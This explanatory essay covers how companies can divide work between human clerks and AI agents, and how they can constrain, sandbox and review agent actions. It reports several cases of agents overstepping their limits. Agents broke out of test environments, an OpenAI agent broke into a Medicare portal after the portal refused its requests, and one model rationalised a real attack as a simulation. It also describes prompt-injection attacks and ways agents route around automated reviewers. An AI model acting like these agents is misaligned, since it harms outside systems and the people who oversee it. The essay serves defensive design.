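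The later version of the Electric Elves used planning software to choose its sequences and made many thousands of decisions over several months. Scerri and colleagues judge those decisions consistently sensible, but they were assessing their own system in their own research group. Users still wanted firmer guarantees, so the researchers added constraints that let a user forbid or require an action. A company can similarly let clerks mark some accounts that the agent must never act on alone.

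### Do people and AI do better together?

Splitting the claims is different from having a clerk and an agent work on the same claim, which is what many companies mean by collaboration. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that each measured a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

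On average, the combination of person and AI did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. When the person was better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

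One study shows this pattern in two tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI system was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and the two together reached 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again reached 73%, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This hypothesis fits the fact that people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they reviewed.

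The findings are a reason not to give the refunds clerk the last word on every claim. The clerk's judgement is more likely to help on unusual claims, but overruling the agent on routine ones, where the agent in the example is more accurate, may add errors. That supports dividing the claims between them in advance, but only three of the experiments tested anything like a fixed division. Their average result was slightly positive, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it's still uncertain whether such divisions work.

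The kind of task also mattered. Combining people and AI reduced performance on tasks where people chose between set options. On tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, there was a gain, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A clerk and an agent might therefore write a good reply to an angry customer together, even if they do worse together at deciding whether the customer is owed money. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, which many designers rely on, made no significant difference.

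Newer evidence concerns agents that can carry out a whole task. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) cites Collaborative Gym, a 2024 test in which people and language-model agents together did better on certain tasks than fully autonomous agents, even when the agents could complete those tasks alone. A human partner can therefore still help an agent that is able to work alone, but the test covers only some tasks, so it doesn't overturn the older average. As models improve, more tasks may move into the group where the AI is better alone, which is where the older combinations did worst. A company can find out which group its own claims belong to by testing the clerk, the agent and the pair on the same sample.

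### Keeping the clerks' skills

A division that works well at first may weaken the people it depends on. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* describes what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation. Machines meant to simplify a job and reduce human involvement can leave people with a more critical and complex role. Efficient and reliable automation can also hide weaknesses in the people expected to take over. The refunds company might not notice that its clerks have forgotten the rules for routine claims until the agent fails in the week before Christmas.

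The concern dates from the start of the field, when Fitts's group listed maintaining skills among the things that could affect a division of work. The argument doesn't show how quickly a clerk's skill would fade, or whether all skills fade equally. New clerks may be the greater worry. They usually learn the returns policy on easy claims, and if the agent takes all of those, the company may eventually have nobody who can handle the hard ones.

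The company could send a random 10% of routine claims to clerks for practice. In the earlier example, those would be 8% of all claims. The clerks get 8% of routine claims wrong and the agent gets 5% wrong, so the overall error rate would rise by 0.24 percentage points, or 24 errors per 10,000 claims. If the practice prevents a rise of more than 1.2 points in the clerks' error rate on unusual claims, it prevents more errors than it causes. It also lets the company keep measuring the clerks' accuracy, which it needs to do to tell whether its split is still right. New clerks would need a larger share of routine claims than experienced ones.

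### Should workers have a say?

Error rates show which division is most accurate, but not which one the clerks would want to work under. Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. After a short recorded interview about their jobs, the workers considered whether they enjoyed particular tasks they knew and whether they feared for their jobs. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI system to do each of those tasks entirely.

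The average rating was above 3, the middle of the scale, for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Workers open to automating a task most often said it would free time for more valuable work. They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or whose loss might threaten their jobs. Preferences also differed between fields. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3.

A panel of 52 AI experts rated agents' ability to do the same tasks. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with the workers' wishes to hand those tasks over. Workers' wishes are therefore poor evidence of what agents can do, and vice versa.

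The survey also used a five-point scale of human involvement, from an agent working entirely alone to one that needs a person continuously. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. On 47.5% of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues interpret this gap as a difference between what workers want and what the technology requires. But they asked workers how much collaboration would be needed to complete the task effectively, not how much they wanted, so part of the gap may be a disagreement about how good the agents were. The workers may have known their tasks better, while the experts may have known the agents better. Agents have also improved since the survey.

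There are practical reasons to consult the clerks. They know which claims go wrong, and they will have to take over when the agent fails. In the World Economic Forum's playbook, subject-matter experts decide what output is acceptable, and on the refunds desk those experts are the experienced clerks. Clerks who had no part in the decision may also ignore the agent's good work, which Vaccaro and colleagues identify as one way that combinations of people and AI fail.

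The clerks' interests can conflict with other people's. They may want to keep an easy task that the agent does better, which would leave customers with more errors. Some may also hide their real opinions. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers worried about surveillance or their jobs may not answer a survey honestly. A sensible compromise is to use measured error rates to rule out divisions that do too much harm, and let the clerks choose among the rest. For example, if the agent and the clerks are about equally accurate on claims for late parcels, the clerks can reasonably choose who handles them.

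Clerks also need a say after the launch, because software that routes claims decides what they do all day. Tomašev and colleagues note that software already assigns people's work in ride-hailing and logistics, and that a growing body of research links such systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks. The most accurate split would give the clerks only unusual claims, many of them from angry customers. Limiting the number of difficult claims per shift would raise the error rate slightly, but it might keep the experienced clerks from leaving, and the 10% error rate on unusual claims depends on them.

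## How are limits on an agent's actions enforced?

Suppose the company lets its agent handle routine claims and refund up to $50 on each. Writing these limits into the agent's standing instructions doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them, because the model processes them as text, alongside the customer's email and everything else it reads.

Instructions can fail through prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that steers the agent towards acts nobody authorised. An attacker can easily try many times, for example by sending a refunds desk 100 emails. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, in one test, such attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times.

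A harmful request may also come from somebody the agent is supposed to obey. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving the coding agent Claude Code a prompt that would leak the colleague's credentials. Claude followed the prompt in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same script would have followed it too. It concludes that only controls outside the agent could have prevented the leak, by restricting which files it could open and where it could send data.

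### One refund, layer by layer

A customer reports that a $40 kettle arrived broken, and the model produces a tool call for a $40 refund. Before any money moves, the call can pass through several checks that don't depend on the model.

The payment system first has to identify who is making a request, which is one reason to give the agent its own account. It is less clear whose permissions should apply when a clerk asks the agent to act. Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have a separate identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend. On the refunds desk, the call could name both the agent and the clerk, and the payment system could allow only what both may do. A trainee clerk who isn't allowed to refund electrical goods then couldn't get the agent to refund them.

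The agent proves its identity with a credential such as a token, which is a string of characters that the payment system accepts in place of a password. A permanent token that worked for any refund would be dangerous if it leaked. Tomašev and colleagues accept standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but they want access to high-stakes systems to last only as long as the task. For the kettle, the company's software could issue a token that allows one refund of up to $40 to the card that paid for the order and expires after ten minutes.

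A narrow token also protects against what security engineers call the confused deputy, a program with valid credentials that an outsider tricks into misusing them. If another email persuades the agent to refund a stranger, the token for the kettle refund won't work for that payment. This protection disappears if the agent can get any token it requests, so the software that issues tokens has to check that the order has an open claim.

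Keeping important credentials away from the agent altogether is safer still. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the user's passwords stay outside the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. That environment receives only a session token with reduced rights, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's own access.

The call then reaches a policy check, a program that compares it with the company's rules. The program might check that the amount is within the limit, that the card matches the order and that the agent has reserved the claim. It blocks any call that no rule allows. Tomašev and colleagues recommend writing such rules as code, so that the company can audit them, keep old versions and test changes before using them. But the program can't check how the kettle broke. If the customer dropped it and isn't owed a refund, the call still passes, because the agent's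 mistake is within its permissions.

The timing of the check matters too. Suppose the program approves the refund at 9:00 and puts it in a queue. At 9:05 the company lowers the agent's limit to $20 because the agent has been misreading a new rule. If the payment system treats everything in the queue as approved, it will still send the $40. To prevent this, Shajari proposes giving the agent's authority a version number that rises whenever the authority changes. Each approval carries the number that was current when the program issued it, and the payment system rejects approvals with an old number. Shajari's software rejected outdated acts this way, though only in simulated trading.

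An isolated environment, or sandbox, restricts what the agent's code can reach. This layer matters most when an agent can run code or browse the web, because the agent could then affect other systems without making a tool call that the policy check covers. The refunds agent's sandbox might connect only to the claims database, the payment system and outgoing mail.

Even a short list of approved destinations can permit more than a company intended. Claude Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers, but an outside report revealed that a user's files could leave through that connection. Anthropic now regards approving a destination as permitting every function available there. Stix and colleagues similarly advise considering every action a resource could enable. For instance, if a company's payment system can also change customers' bank details, an agent that issues refunds should have access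 only to the refund function.

Next, the payment system adds the $40 to what the agent has already paid out and refuses the refund if the total would exceed a spending cap. Finally, the system logs the agent, the clerk, the amount, the version of the rules and the result. The agent should not be able to edit this log. A log helps people investigate mistakes but doesn't prevent them, and it may look normal after a successful attack. Anthropic warns that when planted text has led an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

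### Limits on the total

A $50 cap on each refund doesn't limit the total. At one refund every six seconds, an agent could send a hundred of them, worth $5,000, in ten minutes. The company therefore also needs a cap on the total, set high enough to allow ordinary work. Suppose the agent normally sends 200 refunds over a ten-hour day, averaging $30 each. That is $6,000 a day or $600 an hour, so the company might set caps of $8,000 a day and $1,000 an hour. The table shows the most that a faulty agent could pay out at one refund every six seconds.

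| Limits in force | First hour | Ten-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per refund | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| $50 per refund, $8,000 a day | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| $50 per refund, $8,000 a day, $1,000 an hour | $1,000 | $8,000 |

The hourly cap gives clerks time to notice a fault before the agent uses up the whole day's allowance. It also makes the fault easier to notice, because the agent stops and claims pile up.

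These figures hold only if every copy of the agent shares one total. Twenty copies with separate daily caps could pay out $160,000. The payment system should also reserve the money before it sends a refund. Otherwise two copies could both read a total of $7,960 and each send $40, taking the company over its cap.

A payment system can also cap what an agent spends. Tomašev and colleagues describe AP2, a payment standard for agents in which a company signs a mandate authorising an agent to spend money. The mandate limits how much the company can lose if the agent fails at its task, but it doesn't verify that the agent spent the money well. A spending cap also doesn't protect against harms that involve no spending, such as opening the wrong customer's record.

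### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the refunds agent asks a second agent to find out whether the courier damaged the kettle. The second agent needs to read only one delivery record. If the refunds agent hands over its own token, the second agent can also send money, and so can anyone who manipulates it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule called privilege attenuation, under which an agent that delegates a task can pass on only the authority that the task requires.

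One proposal is to enforce this rule with tokens to which each agent in the chain can add restrictions. A refunds agent might have permission to read the records for one order and refund up to $40. It would give a second agent permission to read the delivery record but not to refund anything. If the second agent then asked a third to translate the courier's notes, it could restrict the token further, to only those notes.

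Companies' existing tools may not support such fine restrictions. Tomašev and colleagues point out that MCP, a popular standard for connecting models to tools, gives the caller full use of a tool or none. A company that relies on MCP has to build narrower limits itself, for example by offering a tool that can only look up a delivery.

Restricting each token doesn't limit total refunds. If an agent with $2,000 left for refunds lets five helpers issue up to $2,000 each, no helper has a higher limit than the first agent, but together they could issue $10,000. The payment system therefore has to count all their refunds against the same $2,000. An agent may also be good at issuing refunds but bad at judging which other agents to trust. Tomašev and colleagues propose separate controls on what an agent may do and what it may let others do, and suggest that an outside verifier could approve some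 transfers of permission.

The company also needs a way to shut down the whole chain. Tomašev and colleagues want software to cancel every active token along it as soon as an agent's record suddenly worsens or monitoring detects suspicious behaviour. For the refunds desk, this means each system has to check, every time it receives a token, that both that token and the original are still valid. If the second agent had its own permanent login, it would keep its access after the refunds agent's token was cancelled. Short expiry times limit how long a token keeps working if a system fails to receive the cancellation.

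Revocation can't recall a refund that has already gone out, and it may interrupt a task halfway. An agent might have cancelled an order but not yet returned the customer's money, so a clerk should receive a list of unfinished claims. Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of their scheme, so it is unclear how often false alarms would shut down agents that were working properly.

### Three ways to isolate an agent

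Isolation reduces the damage an agent can do, but it can also make the agent less useful. Anthropic uses a different design for each of three products.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What it can reach | What the isolation costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing on the user's computer | No lasting workspace or access to the user's own files |
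| Claude Code, for programmers | A sandbox on the user's computer | Files to read, a project folder to change, and no network by default | Little delay, but the user must judge requests to go further |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside the user's own | Folders the user shares and services the user connects | A slower start, and less visibility for security staff |

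Isolation can make an agent easier to use, as it did with Claude Code. At first, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change, command and network connection, and within weeks users were paying less attention to the requests. Anthropic then added the sandbox, where the agent runs largely without interruption, and the number of approval prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic doesn't report whether harmful acts became rarer too, but the remaining prompts should mostly concern acts that cross the sandbox's boundary, where a person's attention is most valuable.

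The right design depends on what the user can judge. A programmer can usually tell what a command would do before approving it. Anthropic doesn't expect this of office workers, so Claude Cowork has a fixed boundary. A single design for everybody would either frustrate experts or leave other users with decisions they can't make. A refunds clerk can judge whether a customer is owed $40 but probably can't judge a database command, so the company can ask clerks about refunds and let its administrators set the technical boundary.

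Stronger isolation also caused problems. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the control loop outside and kept code execution inside, which it considers a minimal loss of security. The virtual machine also shuts out the monitoring software that companies install on employees' computers, so administrators can retrieve records afterwards but can't watch the agent live.

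The agent can still damage whatever the user shares with it. Claude Cowork has a mode that lets the agent change files but not delete them, although overwriting a file can destroy as much as deleting it. Across its products, Anthropic found that established isolation software held up while components it had built itself failed. This is one company's account of its own systems, but it gives the refunds company a reason to prefer standard tools to a filter its own programmers write in a week.

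### Delaying acts and undoing them

Access limits don't prevent mistaken actions that the agent has permission to take, such as the $40 refund to a customer who dropped the kettle. A company can reduce the harm from these by undoing actions afterwards or by staging them, which means preparing an action but waiting before it takes effect.

Suppose the payment system holds each refund for 30 minutes. A fault that produces one $50 refund every six seconds would queue 300 refunds, worth $15,000 in total, before the first was paid, but a clerk who noticed within that time could cancel them all. The delay is useful only if something makes the clerk look, such as an alarm when the hourly total reaches twice its usual level. The company also has to delay related actions until the payment is released. If an email promising the refund goes out immediately, cancelling the payment breaks that promise.

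Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for agents that buy work from one another. The buyer's payment stays in escrow, where neither side can use it, and the work counts as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period. Some errors come to light only after that period, when the seller may already have the money. AP2 has no built-in way to take it back, so the two sides have to settle the matter outside the payment system.

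The company can also hold an email for ten minutes, but once the customer has read it, a clerk can only send a correction. Most disclosures can't be undone either. Leaked passwords and tokens are a partial exception, since the company can revoke the old ones and issue replacements. It can't do that with a customer's home address, so it has to limit beforehand what the agent can read and where the agent can send that information.

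Delaying an action can also cause problems. A customer may not mind waiting half an hour for a refund, but urgent actions, such as stopping a parcel, can't wait that long.

### When agents exceeded their scope in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets. The models had permission to complete a test of their maximum hacking ability. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an Australian government cybersecurity agency, explains that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The test therefore depended heavily on its isolation, which failed because of a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI investigated with outside advisers and published a technical report. The incident led OpenAI and Anthropic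 to review their past runs, and both companies found more cases.

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine visited a portal that provides statistics to researchers from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent then broke in and reached non-public files. OpenAI, whose review uncovered the incident, found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

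The research was permitted, and the portal was a reasonable place to do it, so a list of approved websites would not have prevented the break-in. Preventing it required a limit on what the agent could do there. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and nothing else on OpenAI's side stopped it after the portal refused. The portal was an old system, and its own defences failed. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce to review how it responds to such incidents, and the responsible minister has asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

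The case also shows that a record helps little if nobody examines it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents released to the Australian parliament, dates the break-in to 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, nearly 12 weeks after the break-in, and the agency's staff first saw the message the next day.

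Anthropic's models had permission to practise hacking inside a test environment that another organisation provided. The environment lacked a basic limit, isolation from the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this was due to a misconfiguration, and the models were intentionally being run without their cyber safeguards. They gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

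Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. If that rate were typical, a set of 3,000 trials would have about a 12% chance of including an affected run. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no indication of such severe misbehaviour.

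A letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office adds that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. It also quotes Anthropic's account that one model, Mythos 5, recognised that its planned act would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An instruction to attack only simulated systems would not have restrained a model that believed this.

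Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). It also planned new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, as ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports. Its pre-release tests now include a deliberately misconfigured task that a model can solve only by going beyond its scope.

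Correct configuration would not prevent every such incident. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet. Anthropic acknowledges that the model then took unauthorised actions there. An agent that needs the internet for its task therefore needs limits on what it does online.

All these agents were running without their usual safeguards, so the cases are poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary use exceed their permissions, but they are more useful for deciding how to set up a test. When the refunds company tests its agent on a copy of the payment system, it should use credentials that work only on the copy. If somebody connects the test to the real payment system by mistake, that system will reject the agent's refunds.

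## Does asking a person to approve each act work?

With an approval prompt, the agent waits while a person allows or refuses one proposed act, such as a $40 refund or a command that deletes files. The reviewer can catch mistakes that access limits miss. For example, a clerk who reads a refund claim for a kettle may notice that the customer dropped it. But in the largest experiment so far, reviewers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous acts.

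### What a prompt needs from the reviewer

A clerk who approves refunds has to notice that one claim differs from the 50 before it, know the policy well enough to judge it, and have time to open the order. The clerk must also be free to refuse. If managers count how many claims each clerk closes, or if refusing means handling the claim by hand, approving is easier. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that time pressure and trust in the agent affect how closely people look.

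Finding approvers with enough expertise is harder than it seems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an approver has to judge each step as an expert in the task would, foresee side effects, and keep track of the agent's plan and its earlier acts. Many approval prompts give little help with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. A refunds prompt that reads "Process batch 14?" would also fail to show what the approver is allowing.

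### The August 2026 experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked with a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

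The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which uses a second AI model to review the agent's acts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

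Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that followed 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate didn't change with session length. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter sessions might raise the testers' catch rate from 5% to 17%, but that is still far below the 42% at which reviewing refunds could start to be worth its cost under the earlier rule.

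The exact figures are open to doubt. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Programmers might guard their own files more carefully, but they might also be in more of a hurry.

The experiment also didn't measure whether reviewers approved safe commands. Every substituted command was dangerous, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the substitution at random. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the fall from 17% to 5% would come from differences between testers.

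These problems probably don't account for a gap of 75 percentage points. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which may have favored the automated reviewer, since it does much worse when the danger is ambiguous.

Anthropic's second comparison is weaker. Anthropic took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have done different work from those who chose auto mode. The sample also contains only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag manual and auto sessions for different reasons.

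### What users do with prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but a user can't reject a plan for its approach without reading at least part of it.

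A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the software to stop asking about a kind of command. Without an automated reviewer, these users' commands would often run with no review.

Anthropic's February 2026 study, the source of its "deployment overhang" argument, shows how oversight changes with experience. The study combined records of Claude Code sessions with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

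New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for fairly new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each act to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

The reasons for interrupting give only limited support to that view. The most common reason was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow or did too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous act. The figures therefore show that experienced users usefully steer the agent, but not that they would notice a harmful command in time.

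In the sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls. A company might reasonably want a person to review those and leave the rest to other checks.

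People also had some involvement in a smaller share of tool calls on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes less practical on complex tasks.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

People did better in the closest thing to an independent replication, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan studied 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 acts. Seven of the acts went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

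People who had to approve every act blocked 59.6% of the seven acts they should have questioned. They may have done so much better than the people in Anthropic's experiment because the prompts described each act in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were for acts that deserved questioning. A reviewer who sees one bad act among dozens of good ones has much less reason to stay alert.

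Approval rates also varied widely by act. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. Some participants may have wanted the call, so some of the approvals Yan counts as failures may have been considered choices.

For a second group, a model handled eight safe acts by itself and passed ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the people who saw every prompt, so cutting the number of prompts by almost half did not visibly make people more careful. An automated reviewer that only asks a person can therefore flag every act that goes too far and still let nearly half of them go ahead.

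Reviewers of finished code show a slower version of the decline in Anthropic's experiment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second. Comments on the code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. However, the agents may have started writing better code, which would justify more approvals and perhaps fewer comments. The study had no direct measure of code quality.

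Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its acts as carefully before approving them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% still often approve at least one kind of act without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve acts without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). These figures are self-reported. Heavy users may also both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

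For four of the seven kinds of act, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code gave approval without close review less often. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changes gives developers something concrete to check. On the refunds desk, the equivalent would be a prompt that shows the order, the payment and the customer's message beside the proposed refund.

### How an automated reviewer decides

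Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for an agent's acts. The first lets the agent read and search files, and do what the user's own narrow rules allow, without review. The second lets it change files inside the project folder, because the programmer can usually inspect and reverse those changes. The third sends all other acts, including most commands and web requests, to the reviewing model.

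That model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block the act, it reconsiders, reasoning step by step. The second look cut false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but let through more of the dangerous acts.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an act, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. The reviewer therefore can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job 123, for example, the reviewer may not know whether the agent looked up that number or invented it.

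Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, instead lets its reviewing model open files before deciding. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command to run a script reveals nothing about what the script does. Opening the files lets the reviewer catch a harmful script, but also exposes it to any misleading text they contain. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the acts it sees, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of harmful acts the reviewer misses, so we can't tell from these figures whether it is accurate or merely lenient.

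In both products, a blocked agent is told why and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is present. This fallback catches an agent that keeps trying to reach a forbidden result, but the decision then goes to a person who may approve it as readily as the testers did.

Auto mode's miss rate, the share of dangerous acts it allows, depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation, used deliberately ambiguous tasks. The user's aim was clear, but the request didn't specify how much the agent could change or how risky the work was.

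| Test | Dangerous acts missed |
|---|---|
| Invented attempts to leak data (1,000 acts) | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's invented attacks, after Anthropic had improved auto mode | 7% |
| August experiment (1,053 commands) | 11% |
| Real acts that went beyond what Anthropic's staff had authorised (52 acts) | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, acts that the reviewing model saw | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, all acts | 81.0% |

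The 17% figure comes from only 52 acts, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a clerk who asks the agent to "sort out" a customer's account hasn't asked it to close the account, but the reviewing model might treat those words as consent.

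Ji and colleagues tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks chosen to be difficult, so their rates don't describe ordinary use. But the results show that a reviewer can stop nine in ten clearly dangerous commands and still miss most of the ambiguous ones. In these tests, the reviewer also blocked 31.9% of the safe acts it checked.

More than a third of the acts that changed something never reached the reviewing model, because they were edits to files in the project folder. An agent that couldn't run the expected command sometimes got the same effect by editing a file. The test set-up in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) shows that such edits still skipped the reviewer in October. A company has to check that its reviewer covers every way of producing an effect. If the refunds agent can change the amount owed in a customer's record, a reviewer that reads only refund requests will miss that change.

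In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and writer Simon Willison (2026) finds it plausible that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August experiment. He also wanted more independent confirmation that it resists planted instructions. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded. Because these were 72 scenarios run ten times each, the earlier rule for error-free trials supports a success rate below about 4%, not 0.4%. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model, and an attacker who adapts to the current one might do better. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

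Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, although it found that people catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The recommendation and the finding are compatible if an engineer who knows the system gives one important change far more attention than a tester gives the fiftieth prompt of the day. But developers who worked on safety-critical systems told Wu and colleagues that they approved most kinds of act without close review more often than other developers did, so high stakes don't guarantee that attention.

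### Automation bias and rules that require oversight

Two older findings help explain why people approve bad acts. One is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. A habituated clerk no longer reads the prompts. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. A clerk with this bias might read a claim, doubt it and approve it anyway because the agent is usually right.

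Habituation and excessive trust need different remedies. Showing fewer prompts may reduce habituation, but it won't help a clerk who trusts the agent too much. That clerk needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the original order. Alternatively, the clerk could decide a few claims before seeing the agent's answer. Attackers may exploit both weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

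In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect of them. Nominal oversight can then make matters worse by making a faulty system look acceptable and shifting blame to the person who was supposed to catch its errors. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

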